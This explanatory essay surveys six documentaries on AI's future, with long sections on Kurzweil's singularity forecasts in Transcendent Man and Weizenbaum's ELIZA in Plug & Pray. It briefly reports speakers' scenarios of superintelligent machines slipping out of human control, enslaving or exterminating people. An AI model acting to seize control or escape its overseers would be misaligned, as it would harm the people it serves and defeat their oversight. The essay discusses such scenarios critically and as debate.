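# Feature documentaries on AI futures and risk, 2009 to 2020

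## The six films and the ideas they assume

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things people need intelligence for, such as recognising a face, driving a car or holding a conversation. Between 2009 and 2020, several documentary directors asked where the field was heading and how it would affect humanity. Six of their films cover most of the answers, from the hope that people will escape death by merging with machines to the fear that machines will wipe out humanity.

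All six films are feature-length, came out between 2009 and 2020, and deal with AI's future as a whole. This excludes films about a single use of the technology, such as *Drone* (2014), an earlier documentary on automated weapons by the director of *iHuman*. The six are a selection, since other documentaries also meet these criteria. Werner Herzog's *Lo and Behold* only just meets them because its subject is the internet, but it qualifies through its questions about the future. For example, in *Lo and Behold Reveries of the Connected World*, a programme note for the Sundance festival, Vaughn (2016) asks whether the internet will one day dream of its own existence or understand love.

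| Film | Director | Country | Premiere | General release | Running time | Leading idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Transcendent Man* | Barry Ptolemy | US | 25 April 2009, Tribeca Film Festival, New York | US, online and on demand, 1 March 2011 | 83 min (95 at Tribeca) | People will merge with machines and so overcome ageing and death |
| *Plug & Pray* | Jens Schanze | Germany | 26 January 2010, FIPA festival, Biarritz | German cinemas, 11 November 2010 | 91 min | People are not machines, and the dream of rebuilding them is a mistake |
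| *Lo and Behold, Reveries of the Connected World* | Werner Herzog | US | 23 January 2016, Sundance Film Festival, Utah | US cinemas and home video, 19 August 2016 | 98 min | Society depends on connected machines that it barely understands |
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* | Chris Paine | US | 5 April 2018, Los Angeles | US cinemas, 17 August 2018 | 78 min | People may lose control of what they have built |
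| *iHuman* | Tonje Hessen Schei | Norway and Denmark | 23 November 2019, IDFA festival, Amsterdam | UK, 10 December 2020 | 99 min | AI gives a few companies and states the power to watch and steer everyone else |
| *We Need to Talk About A.I.* | Leanne Pooley | New Zealand | None in the listings | Online, April 2020 | 83 to 92 min | Machines that design better machines could end humanity or enrich it |

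### Dates and versions

Reference works disagree about dates mostly because a film's festival premiere, cinema run and online release can fall in different years. *Transcendent Man* premiered on 25 April 2009, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Transcendent Man film premieres at Tribeca Film Festival* (2009), and screened again three days later with a panel discussion. Viewers outside the festivals had to wait until 2011. Ptolemy seems to have shortened the film early on, since Tribeca Film Festival's *Transcendent Man* lists it at 95 minutes and IDFA's *Transcendent Man*, for the International Documentary Film Festival Amsterdam that November, lists it at 84.

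According to the German database filmportal, *Plug & Pray* was shown in Biarritz in January 2010 and in German cinemas that November, and *Lo and Behold* was shown at Sundance on 23 January 2016. The Numbers' *Lo And Behold Reveries Of The Connected World* gives a single date for the cinema and home-video releases of Herzog's film.

The premiere date for Paine's film comes from a press release, Cinetic Media and Papercut Films' *Artificial Intelligence Documentary Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), and the August cinema date from a documentary blog post, What Not to Doc's *In Theatres* (2018). The film was also available on video on demand (VOD) within a week, according to What Not to Doc's *On VOD* (2018). IDFA's *iHuman* page lists the Amsterdam screening of Schei's film as its world premiere. Taylor's *iHuman* (2020) dates the film's British release, in independent cinemas, to a little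 over a year later.

*We Need to Talk About A.I.* has the most inconsistent dates of the six films. It was released online in 2020, on 6 April according to the Danish Film Institute and on 20 April according to Spacific Films, Pooley's own company, perhaps because different countries got the film on different days. NZ On Screen's trailer page gives the year 2021 without specifying an event, but this cannot be the year of first release because the same page quotes reviews from May and June 2020. Movies Anywhere lists 22 October 2019, also without specifying an event.

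The running time of Pooley's film also varies. It is 83 minutes in Denmark, 86 on Apple TV's page for *We Need to Talk About A.I.* and 92 on the page of its distributor, Universal Pictures. European video often runs at 25 frames a second and cinema at 24, which alone would shorten 86 minutes to 83. The 92-minute figure is harder to explain.

The films were shot well before any of these dates. Schanze worked on *Plug & Pray* from 2006 to 2009, and his main speaker, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, died in March 2008, almost two years before the premiere. Schei said in Business Doc Europe's *iHuman* (2019) interview that she had spent close to five years inside the AI industry. Apple TV lists a 2017 copyright date for Pooley's film. A forecast in one of these films may therefore be some years older than the release date suggests.

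### The vocabulary

The *singularity* is a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that people can no longer foresee or follow events. The usual mechanism is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI designs better AI, which in turn designs better AI. The producer's synopsis of GFC Films' *We Need to Talk About A.I.* describes this process as computers creating smarter successors at an exponential pace, without human help.

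Festival programmes for *Transcendent Man* use the word "singularity" differently. Tribeca Film Festival describes it as a time when humans and machines fuse into godlike beings who might live forever, and IDFA describes it as roughly the moment when man and machine become one. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author at the centre of the film, expects the runaway progress and the merger to happen together. But machines could surpass people without merging with them, and that possibility frightens many of the speakers in the later films.

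*Transhumanism* is the view that people should use technology to exceed the limits of the human body and mind, including death. Scientific American's review of Ptolemy's film described Kurzweil's belief in nearly the same terms and said he expected this to happen within a few decades. Transhumanism is a claim about what would be good, whereas the singularity is a forecast, so someone can expect the singularity and dread it.

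*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. A *superintelligence* would be far more capable than people at nearly all of that work. Suppose a drug company asks each for a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The AGI works like a good chemist. It reads the literature, proposes a compound and gets some things wrong, and its human colleagues can follow its notes. It could also do the company's tax return. The superintelligence finds a cure that all the world's chemists together would not have found in fifty years, and they may be unable to work out why the cure works.

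Speakers and publicists often conflate AGI and superintelligence. Kempler, in *iHuman Review*, correctly defines AGI as a machine that could learn any intellectual task a human can. But Business Doc Europe, writing about the same film, explains AGI as technology beyond the competence of any human. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, predicts in *iHuman* an AGI a thousand times as smart as a person, according to Halifax Bloggers' *#LDF2020 Review — iHuman* (2020). On the usual definitions, that is a superintelligence. The conflation is understandable because the owner of one AGI could run thousands of copies of it at high speed, and the step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. Still, a viewer who hears a date for "AGI" has to ask whether the speaker means a machine that matches humans or one that far exceeds them.

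An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count even if it killed no one. Descriptions of Pooley's film rely heavily on this idea but apply it to different machines. According to the synopsis in the New Zealand Film Commission's *We Need to Talk About A.I.*, superintelligence would be the biggest threat humanity has ever faced. Spacific Films' *About Leanne Pooley Filmmaker* gives the film's subject as the existential risk and the benefits of AGI.

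### What there was to film

The capabilities described here are out of date. In 2009 computers could beat grandmasters at chess, read printed text aloud and take dictation with frequent mistakes, but they could not reliably name the objects in an ordinary photograph. Robots were clumsy, but they looked better on film. According to DOK.fest München's programme note for *Plug & Pray*, prototypes of intelligent military vehicles could not get through a cornfield.

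By 2016, neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, had matched people on a standard test of labelling photographs. In March of that year, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Herzog's film had premiered two months earlier. His crew had gone to Carnegie Mellon University, where he interviewed an engineer about a four-limbed robot named CHIMP (Rea and Spice, 2016, *CMU Scientists Star in Werner Herzog’s Latest Film*).

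In 2020, programs could translate between major languages, identify a face in a crowd and generate a photograph of a person who did not exist. OpenAI's GPT-3, which wrote pages of fluent text but made elementary reasoning errors, appeared at the end of May, after Pooley's film had gone online. As of late 2026, AI agents regularly complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and mathematicians have used AI to solve problems that had been open for over a century.

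None of the six directors could film an AGI, then. They could film people talking about one.

### How an interview documentary argues

All six films are, to varying degrees, interview documentaries, which consist mainly of edited interviews, with archive footage, graphics or narration in between. The director can convey a thesis through the selection and order of the material without stating it.

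The Film Collaborative's *Do You Trust This Computer?* lists 26 speakers for a 78-minute film, which would give each of them three minutes if nothing else appeared on screen. They have less than that because the film includes a great deal of other material. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ lays out a scary case* (2018) found the speakers articulate but without time for more than the basics. They include Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and Jonathan Nolan, co-creator of *Westworld*, a television series about robots that turn on people. The format gives both much the same authority, although only Russell has done research on AI.

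Then the editor sets one statement against another. Pooley's experts spoke in separate interviews and were not debating each other. Pooley and her editor chose which answer would follow which, and so who would seem to win. A speaker may never have heard the crushing reply that follows on screen. Even so, Apple TV promises that the experts "clash", and Greg Wheeler, a critic whom NZ On Screen quotes, enjoyed the way they "duel it out in separate interviews".

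Including critics does not make a film neutral either. Ptolemy interviews Kurzweil's opponents as well as his admirers, but Barker (2009), in *Film review*, still found the film "transparently" on Kurzweil's side. In Scientific American's account, Ptolemy presents Kurzweil as a brilliant man who has always risen above other people's doubts. An audience that accepts this story may expect each new critic to be proved wrong too.

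The filmmakers use clips from fiction to show what they could not film. Paine uses *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films, which What Not to Doc observed are closer to most viewers' idea of AI than the present-day systems he documents. A scene from a thriller can make a vague warning concrete, but it is not evidence about real machines. Pooley goes further and has Keir Dullea narrate, who played the astronaut the computer HAL locks out of the spaceship in *2001*. Footage of real machines needs the same caution. Paine champions the da Vinci surgical robot, but Kirby Dick's documentary *The Bleeding Edge* portrays it much less favorably.

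Music and animation influence viewers without making claims that anyone could check. With a different score, the interviews in Schei's *iHuman* might only have made people curious. The Norwegian Film Institute's *iHuman will have its World Premiere at IDFA* bills the film as a political thriller. One Room With View's *iHuman review* (2020) compares it to a horror film because of its score and its digital artwork, which turns AI into a monster. Amber Wilkinson of *Screen Daily*, in a passage that also appears in DocPoint's *iHuman*, complained of a "portentous" score and a sense that Schei was always exploring the worst case.

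On-screen text carries special weight because no speaker can answer it. An opening card affects how the audience hears the rest of the film, and a closing card is the last statement before the credits. 500 Days of Film reports that Schei opens with the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that success in creating AI would be the greatest event in human history and might also be the last. The remark comes from a 2014 newspaper article that Hawking wrote with three other scientists, where the sentence continues, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". Leaving out that clause makes a call for research sound like a prophecy.

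An edited sentence in a film is weaker evidence of a speaker's view than a paper or a book, mainly because few viewers will know whether part of it was cut. The speaker was answering a question that the audience usually doesn't hear. An editor then kept a few seconds of perhaps an hour of talk, and conditions and second thoughts are the easiest things to cut. In a paper or book, the writer picks every word, defines the terms, cites the evidence and has to defend the result. The film does prove that the speaker said those words, and it is good evidence of what the director thinks. There is often a better source for the speakers' own positions. Max Tegmark, the physicist who appears in the films by Paine, Schei and Pooley, set out his views at length in *Life 3.0* (2017), and Russell did so in *Human Compatible* (2019).

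## The promise of merging with machines: Transcendent Man

*Transcendent Man* grew out of Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), so viewers can check most of his claims on screen against what he wrote. Barry Ptolemy, who had never directed a feature, and his co-producer Felicia Ptolemy read the book in 2006. In *Transcending the Status Quo with Transcendent Man*, Felicia Ptolemy calls it the most profound and inspiring work they had ever come across. Kurzweil quickly agreed to their pitch and licensed them the rights to the book. They followed him for two years through more than 25 cities in five countries and interviewed over 70 other people. In 2011 they released the film themselves, with a screening tour, an iTunes launch and a cinema broadcast.

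Felicia Ptolemy says Kurzweil had no creative input and first saw the film two weeks before its premiere, too late for changes. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* calls it a "vanity documentary" that Kurzweil made, but the film he produced was a different one, named after his book. But the Ptolemys admired Kurzweil before they met him and needed his cooperation for two years, so viewers shouldn't expect an investigation.

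People listened to Kurzweil because of his record as an inventor. At 17 he went on the television show *I've Got a Secret* and played a piano piece composed by a computer he had built at home. Ptolemy shows the clip near the start of the film, according to Think with Google's *Transgressive Man*. Kurzweil later developed a machine that reads print aloud to blind people, a music synthesizer and commercial speech recognition software.

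The film opens with Kurzweil in silhouette, brooding on death. He then adds cheerfully that he goes back to thinking about how he is not going to die. He has open-heart surgery during the film, according to Resilience's *Kurzweil* (2011), and swallows 200 pills a day in the hope of living until technology can keep him alive.

### The argument, step by step

The whole case depends on the *law of accelerating returns*, Kurzweil's claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each advance speeds the next. Engineers design new computers on the best existing ones, so better computers shorten the wait for the next generation. Cheaper computing also attracts more investment, which shortens the wait further. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how much calculating speed $1,000 bought in 49 machines from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled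 every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

Any single way of building computers eventually reaches a limit. Kurzweil argues that this limit pressures engineers to find another way, and that they have done this four times since the US census of 1890. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

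He then extends the law beyond computers. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) argues that any technology follows it once it becomes an information technology, and that medicine became one when scientists read the genome. His favourite example is the Human Genome Project. In 1990 its scientists transcribed one ten-thousandth of the genome, and after seven years they had 1%. At a steady pace, the rest would have taken centuries, but the output was doubling every year, and seven more doublings turn 1% into 128%. The project finished in 2003. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress*, he also calls nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) an information technology whose capability doubles about every year.

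Kurzweil puts the brain's capacity at 20 quadrillion operations a second, according to *I, Robot*, a *Newsweek* profile (Lyons, 2009). He expects that by 2029 computers will be that fast, scientists will have worked out how the brain functions, and programmers will be able to reproduce it. He predicts that the machines will then design better machines, and that people will be able to keep up only by merging with them. By 2045, he expects nanobots, robots small enough to travel in the blood, to destroy diseases before they spread, and computers to add to human intelligence. Kurzweil has kept to both dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he promises an AI that by 2029 can do everything any human can, and a billionfold gain in intelligence through merging by 2045.

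Accounts differ on when Kurzweil expects death to end. Think with Google gives 2029, and Lyons gives 2045, when Kurzweil would be 97. The dates are compatible if medicine improves gradually. Once people's remaining life expectancy grows by more than a year every year, they can go on living even if a complete cure for ageing is still many years away.

### How much rests on the doubling time

Something that doubles every *d* years grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* years. With yearly doubling, it doubles 30 times in 30 years and grows by a factor of 1,073,741,824. If each doubling takes 18 months instead, it doubles only 20 times in the same period and grows by a factor of 1,048,576, about a thousandth as much.

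| Doubling time | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 30 years | Time to grow a billionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,000 times | 1 billion times | 30 years |
| 18 months | 100 times | 1 million times | 45 years |
| 2 years | 32 times | 33,000 times | 60 years |
| 3 years | 10 times | 1,000 times | 90 years |

Kurzweil's own chance of escaping death through the merger depends on a difference of a few months in how long computers take to double in performance. If the merger needs computers a billion times better than those of 2009, yearly doubling would produce them in 2039, when he would be 91. Doubling every 18 months would produce them in 2054, when he would be 106, and doubling every two years in 2069, when he would be 121.

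Kurzweil's favourite comparison assumes a still faster pace. He told Lyons that his phone was a billion times better value than the computer he had used as a student at MIT about 40 years earlier, and that the next 25 years would bring the same gain again. A billionfold gain takes about 30 doublings, which means one every 16 months over 40 years but one every 10 months over 25. The forecast therefore needs the doubling time to keep shrinking, which a viewer can doubt while still accepting exponential growth.

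There were already reasons to doubt it. Kurzweil derived yearly doubling from two trends: chips held twice as many transistors every two years, and the smaller transistors also ran twice as fast, which together made a fourfold gain. Processor speeds largely stopped rising around 2005, before the Ptolemys began filming. Manufacturers turned to putting several processors on one chip, which helps only if a program can divide its work among them. (AI programs turned out to be very good at this.)

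Errors about the starting point matter much less. Kurzweil had predicted a supercomputer with the brain's 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, but the fastest machine that year reached little more than one quadrillion. In a letter to *Newsweek* he pointed out that IBM was building a 20-quadrillion machine for 2012. It arrived on time, so although his figure for 2009 was nearly 20 times too high, the prediction came true only three years late. Even if the brain turns out to need a thousand times more computing than he assumed, yearly doubling would close the gap in ten years. His forecast depends on the doubling continuing at the same pace. If it stopped after 20 years instead of 30, computers would be a thousand times weaker than he forecast.

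### Whether the trend leads where he expects

Neil Gershenfeld, who directs MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms, remarks in the film that Kurzweil starts from steps and principles everybody accepts and arrives at conclusions nobody accepts. This doesn't refute Kurzweil, because sound arguments sometimes have surprising conclusions. But people who accept each step usually mean that it is likely. If five steps are each 80% likely, given the ones before, the chance that all of them are true is only about a third, and Kurzweil is much more confident in his conclusion than that.

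Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, accepts the exponential curves but disputes the timing. He says in the film that the technologies that would have to come before immortality are not here. Kurzweil replies in Think with Google that Kelly is "thinking linearly". He agrees that the precursors are missing but expects exponential progress to supply them, as it supplied the other 99% of the genome. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the genome scientists had a working method in 1990 and knew how many letters they had to read, so they could measure their progress. Nobody had a method for moving a mind into a computer or could say whether the work was 1% done.

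Kelly also finds it convenient that Kurzweil predicts the singularity will arrive just in time for him to benefit. In *The Immortalist*, a review for *Science*, Shermer (2011) makes this a general warning about prophets who expect the biggest event in history within their own lifetimes. So many have been wrong that a new one should need unusually good evidence. This does not prove Kurzweil wrong, because if such an event ever happens, it will happen in somebody's lifetime. The objection is also stronger against his date for immortality, which he badly wants, than against his date for human-level AI.

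It is also unclear what counts as an information technology. Kurzweil grants that the law does not cover razors, even though they went from one blade to four, but he does include solar power. He tells Colin Powell, the former US secretary of state, that solar technology doubles every two years and is eight doublings away from meeting all of America's energy needs. Eight doublings would take 16 years, until about 2024. Solar panels did become roughly 90% cheaper in the decade after the premiere, yet they supplied only about 7% of US electricity in 2024 and a smaller share of all energy. Kurt Cobb, the energy writer who reviewed the film for Resilience, had given a likely reason in 2011: somebody has to mine the minerals, build the factories and install the panels. Adding more panels requires this physical work even though a better design can be copied at almost no cost.

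### Biology

William Hurlbut, a physician at Stanford University, objects that Kurzweil promises more than biology supports. However, reviewers mostly remember Hurlbut's religious argument. He is a practising Christian who believes that people overcome death spiritually, and this gave Kurzweil's admirers an easy reason to dismiss him.

*The Immortal Ambitions of Ray Kurzweil*, a Scientific American review by the magazine's former editor John Rennie, makes a stronger scientific case against Kurzweil. Rennie complains that Kurzweil calls genes software without addressing the problems with the metaphor, and that he ignores neuroscientists' objections to uploading a mind. The science behind his supplements also sometimes depends on a selective reading of the research. Kurzweil offers his own health as evidence. According to MIT Technology Review, he developed diabetes at 35 and says he reversed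 it with supplements. But he also exercises and follows a strict diet, so his single case can't show that the supplements were responsible.

Kurzweil replies to the biologists that medicine used to advance by lucky discoveries but can now edit the body's genetic program. RNA interference switches genes off, and gene therapy adds new ones. He was right that both would work, and doctors now use them against a limited number of diseases. But ageing involves many processes at once, and testing whether a treatment lengthens life takes years, however fast the computers are. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that life expectancy would pass 100 by 2019. US life expectancy in 2019 was about 79, roughly the same as when the film premiered.

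### War and subjection

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, had electrodes implanted under his skin and used them to control a robotic hand. He is as keen on merging with machines as Kurzweil but thinks a "Terminator scenario" is possible, in which intelligent machines give the orders and enslave or exterminate people. Kurzweil answered, according to Lyons, that machines would honour people as their ancestors. AI researchers heavily criticised him for this at a panel after the Tribeca premiere.

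Kurzweil and Warwick are closer on this than they seem. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control" and that keeping a hand on the plug was an illusion. He still expected unenhanced people to find the new intelligences willing servants, since looking after them would take only a trivial part of the machines' power. That is a reason to think kind machines could easily look after people, but it does not explain why machines would be kind to less intelligent beings, when people have not treated apes especially well.

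Hugo de Garis, who ran an artificial brain laboratory at Xiamen University in China, fears that before any machine takes over, there will be a war between people who want to build godlike machines and people willing to fight to stop them. He calls it the *Artilect War*, from "artificial intellect". Kurzweil quipped that it would be like the US military fighting the Amish, the Christian communities who shun much modern technology.

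It is a good joke, but it depends on the war starting after one side has the machines. If the opponents, who might include governments and armies, expected to become that weak, they would have reason to attack earlier, while both sides had the same weapons. Predicting the winner also doesn't address de Garis's worry about how many people would die.

Kurzweil's more serious argument against giving up the dangerous technologies is that a ban would deprive people of cures for diseases such as cancer, require a totalitarian government to enforce it, and drive the work underground, where it would be more dangerous. He prefers safeguards such as the guidelines that biologists agreed on at Asilomar, California, in 1975, and defences like those against computer viruses. His critics often leave this out. In his letter to *Newsweek*, he objected to Lyons's picture of him just sitting there smiling,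 and noted that he had worked with the US Army on defences against the abuse of biotechnology.

### Rebuilding Fredric Kurzweil

Kurzweil's father Fredric, a composer and conductor, died of heart disease in 1970 at 58, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil keeps his father's papers, music and photographs in a storage room, and Reason's *Briefly Noted* mentions dry-cleaning receipts there too. He hopes that nanobots will one day build his father a new body from DNA taken from the grave, and that an AI program will build a mind from the documents and the memories of people who knew Fredric.

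Even if it works perfectly, and a man with Fredric's face sits down at the piano and greets his son, that man might not be Fredric. Philosophers distinguish being exactly like someone from being that person, and Kurzweil needs the second if he wants his father back. Two new copies of the same book, for example, are exactly alike but are still separate books.

Kurzweil thinks a person is a pattern, like the shape water makes as it flows past a rock. In *Who am I — What am I*, an essay he republished for the 15th anniversary of his book, he considers whether he is simply the molecules in his body and decides against it because the body keeps replacing them. He also rejects the common view that a person survives as long as a body, or at least a brain, continues. The new Fredric fails that test, since his body would be new and the old brain decayed long ago.

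On the pattern view, Fredric could in principle return, but only if someone had the pattern. Uploading a living person would start from the brain that holds it, whereas the project to recreate Fredric starts from letters, receipts and other people's recollections. These don't include what he thought on a walk in 1950 and never mentioned, so the program would have to invent it. The result might convince everyone who knew him and still be wrong about most of his inner life.

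Duplicates are another problem. If nanobots can build one Fredric, they can build two, and the two would soon have different memories and opinions. They cannot both be the one man who died in 1970, and neither has a better claim than the other. Kurzweil has similarly admitted that if someone copied him overnight, he would not be content to let them throw away the original.

In *Plug & Pray*, Joseph Weizenbaum rejects the comparison of people with machines from the start. Rennie wonders why Kurzweil would accept such a thin imitation as his father, Fredric, and thinks a sharper film would have asked him. Kurzweil later helped make a very modest imitation. *Artificial* (2023), a graphic memoir by his daughter Amy, describes a chatbot that answers questions with sentences from Fredric's writings. It may comfort the family without anyone having to believe that it is Fredric.

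### The reviews

Most reviewers liked the film more than its argument. Rennie found it clever and entertaining but "too starstruck and reverent". His main complaint is that Ptolemy gives the critics time to disagree but never shows anyone arguing with Kurzweil face to face, so viewers cannot tell who has the better reasons. This is a fair criticism, because an audience needs to hear Kurzweil's answer to Kelly about linear thinking together with the question of whether the genome is a good comparison.

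Shermer gave Ptolemy more credit for including opponents. They range from Gershenfeld to Chuck Missler, a Christian broadcaster who also expects the present generation to see the world transformed, but by Armageddon. Shermer found the film sad, though he thought Ptolemy meant it to be uplifting. To him, Kurzweil was in agony over his father's death and seemed more intent on resurrecting him than on rescuing humanity. Barker objected to the film's partisanship but thought it an insightful study that raised some hard questions and left as many unanswered. The Reason review criticized the film for including too much about Kurzweil's psychology and too little about how the technology would work.

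The warmest review came from David Cowan, a technology investor whom Kurzweil's son had invited to a screening. Cowan writes in MIT Technology Review that de Garis and Hurlbut at first seemed more grounded than Kurzweil, but that the audience began to wonder who the madman was as de Garis went on about his war and Hurlbut about his faith. Ptolemy had edited the film so that Kurzweil did not need to answer either man.

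One of Ptolemy's edits annoyed Kurzweil. During a radio or television call-in, a caller labels him a crackpot, and the camera lingers on his sad face. Cowan saw wounded dignity in his expression. At a New York screening, an audience member asked Kurzweil why the word hurt him. Kurzweil asked how the man knew that it did, then said that the film "didn't show my actual reaction". Ptolemy, who was on stage with him, did not comment. If Kurzweil is right, editing created one of the film's most sympathetic moments, and he had no power to remove it.

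### The 86% claim

At the same screening, someone asked Kurzweil what he had got wrong. He replied that he had reviewed his old predictions and that about 86% were correct. The figure comes from his 2010 review of 147 predictions for 2009 that he made in his 1990s book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It combines the 115 he judged entirely correct with the 12 he judged "essentially correct". He judged another 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

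Kurzweil used "essentially correct" for predictions that had not come true by 2009 but that he thought were only a few years away. Without those 12 predictions, his score is 78%. The total number of predictions is also uncertain. Early in 2010 he had counted 108 in the same book and scored himself at 94%, according to Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* in IEEE Spectrum.

Rennie's larger objection is that Kurzweil interprets his own predictions too generously. The book predicted that by 2009 people would wear at least a dozen networked computers and that three-dimensional chips would be commonly used. Kurzweil counted the chip prediction as correct because manufacturers used such chips in image sensors and some other parts, but his own review cites a forecast that the most advanced kind would have 6% of the chip market by 2015. He also defended a prediction about displays that project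 images onto the eye by saying he had never claimed they would be common. By this standard, a niche product could count as "commonly" used, and a prediction that didn't include the word could count as correct if one working example existed.

Others scored the predictions much lower. In Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), volunteers from LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, judged slightly under a third of them true, about a third false and the rest somewhere in between. Alex Knapp of *Forbes* thought most of them were wrong, according to *The New Atlantis*.

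The volunteers' assessment also had problems. One prediction was that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and the next was that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The first was false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks even though roads had barely changed. Many of the predictions also depend on the same trend in computing, so they tend to be right or wrong together. No one knows how well another well-informed forecaster would have scored with predictions made in 1999. Getting a third of 147 detailed predictions right might be quite impressive. But Kurzweil gave himself the 86% score under rules that few others would accept, and it should not add to anyone's confidence in his prediction for 2029.

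His errors in timing are more informative than the percentage. When he was asked at the screening for a mistake, he named self-driving cars, which he had expected to be common by then. He said they were a few years off, citing Google's tests. Robotaxis now carry paying passengers in a number of cities, but most cars still need a driver. He had also predicted that a US company would be worth a trillion dollars by 2009, and Apple reached that value in 2018. He was right about the direction in both cases but early by about a decade or more.

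### The 2029 date in late 2026

The film's 2029 date for human-level AI has held up far better than most of its 2009 viewers would have guessed. AI models now complete day-long programming jobs, help solve old mathematical problems, and write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Forecasts that AI will match humans at most intellectual work by 2029 are now fairly common.

Kurzweil's own wording sets a harder standard, which is an AI that can do everything any human can. Such an AI would have to be able to fix a leaking pipe in a house it had never seen, and robots are well behind AI models that work on a computer. Kurzweil also has a $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass as human by 2029. Chatbots already pass as human in short text conversations, but the bet requires judges to question the machine for hours.

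Kurzweil was less right about how it would happen. He expected scientists to work out how the brain functions and engineers to copy it. Instead, companies trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and researchers still understand neither the brain nor the networks very well. Computing also got cheaper more slowly than he assumed. By most estimates, the amount of computing a dollar buys has doubled about every two years since the film, not every year. AI companies made up much of the difference by spending far more. Kurzweil can fairly say that his law allowed for this, since it includes growing investment, but spending cannot keep doubling for decades as he thought technology would.

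The merger is much further from schedule. Surgeons have put implants in the brains of some paralysed patients, who can move a cursor by thinking, but nobody has nanobots in their blood. A LessWrong commenter who looked at Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 likewise found that his software forecasts were often good, while those about hardware and biology were too optimistic. This matters for the argument with Warwick, since Kurzweil was calm about superhuman machines largely because he expected people to become superhuman with them. That will not have happened if AI arrives in 2029 and the nanobots do not.

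## The objection that people are not machines: Plug & Pray

Ray Kurzweil also appears in *Plug & Pray*, where the German director Jens Schanze contrasts his views with those of Joseph Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum, a former professor of computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought merging humans with machines was a terrible idea. In the opening scene, he sits in his Berlin flat with a new laptop that won't do what he wants. Michael Baute writes in the teaching site kinofenster's dossier on the film that Weizenbaum can only wait and pray. The title plays on "plug and play", the advertising promise that a device would work as soon as its owner connected it.

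Hutter (2011) points out in *Alte Liebe rostet*, a review for the Berlin weekly *Jungle World*, that Weizenbaum helped build one of the first computers as a student in Detroit in 1948, the year Kurzweil was born. A viewer who doesn't know him might take him for an old man baffled by computers.

Schanze knew little about AI until he met Weizenbaum in 2005. He planned a portrait of him, then widened the film to include the research that Weizenbaum was attacking. He shot it in Berlin, Boston, Genoa, Munich and Osaka. Weizenbaum died in March 2008, before it was finished. The film has no narrator, so Schanze conveys his opinions through the pictures and the editing. Weizenbaum listens to Bach and talks about life and death in a boat on the river Spree, while most of the roboticists sit in bare offices and laboratories shown in cold colours.

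### ELIZA

Weizenbaum owed his fame to ELIZA, a program that let people hold a typed conversation with a computer. Weizenbaum (1966) compared the program to a foreigner who catches only a couple of words and wants to seem interested. When someone tells him "I am very unhappy these days", he understands only "I am" and asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days. The trick works for any sentence that begins with "I am", whatever the rest means.

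ELIZA scans each sentence for keywords, some of which outrank others. Each keyword has templates that split the sentence into pieces, and each template has stock replies that reuse those pieces. For "It seems that you hate me", one template looks for "you" with "me" somewhere after it. It extracts the text between them, "hate", and ELIZA replies "What makes you think I hate you". ELIZA would reuse a nonsense verb in the same way. When it finds no keyword, it makes an empty remark or returns to something from earlier in the conversation.

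In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user types "my boyfriend made me come here". ELIZA swaps the pronouns and answers "Your boyfriend made you come here". The user adds that he says she is depressed much of the time, and ELIZA replies that it is sorry to hear it. Much later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. ELIZA had found no keyword and was reusing an earlier line, though the reply looks like the insight of a good listener. The conversation was genuine. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that the original code, once running again, gave the published replies except in two places.

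Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA could therefore seem to understand a patient without doing so, as long as its replies didn't undermine that assumption.

Weizenbaum wrote the 1966 paper expecting that readers who saw how the program worked would stop thinking of it as intelligent and see it as a curiosity. That didn't happen. According to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*, his secretary, who had watched him build the program, sat down to use it and soon asked him to leave the room. Some psychotherapists proposed treating patients with such programs, which angered him more. He later wrote that brief contact with a simple program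 "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

"Delusional" is probably too strong. The secretary's request doesn't prove that she thought anyone was there, since people also want privacy to write a diary. *Künstliche Intelligenz zwischen Mythos und Kritik*, a booklet from Berlin's Weizenbaum-Institut, suggests that hardly anyone seriously took ELIZA for an intelligent being, although some users felt understood. The more worrying lesson is that knowing how a program works doesn't stop people from responding to it as if someone were listening. In 2023 OpenAI's head of safety reported feeling "heard & warm" after talking to ChatGPT about stress, and wondered whether this was what therapy was like.

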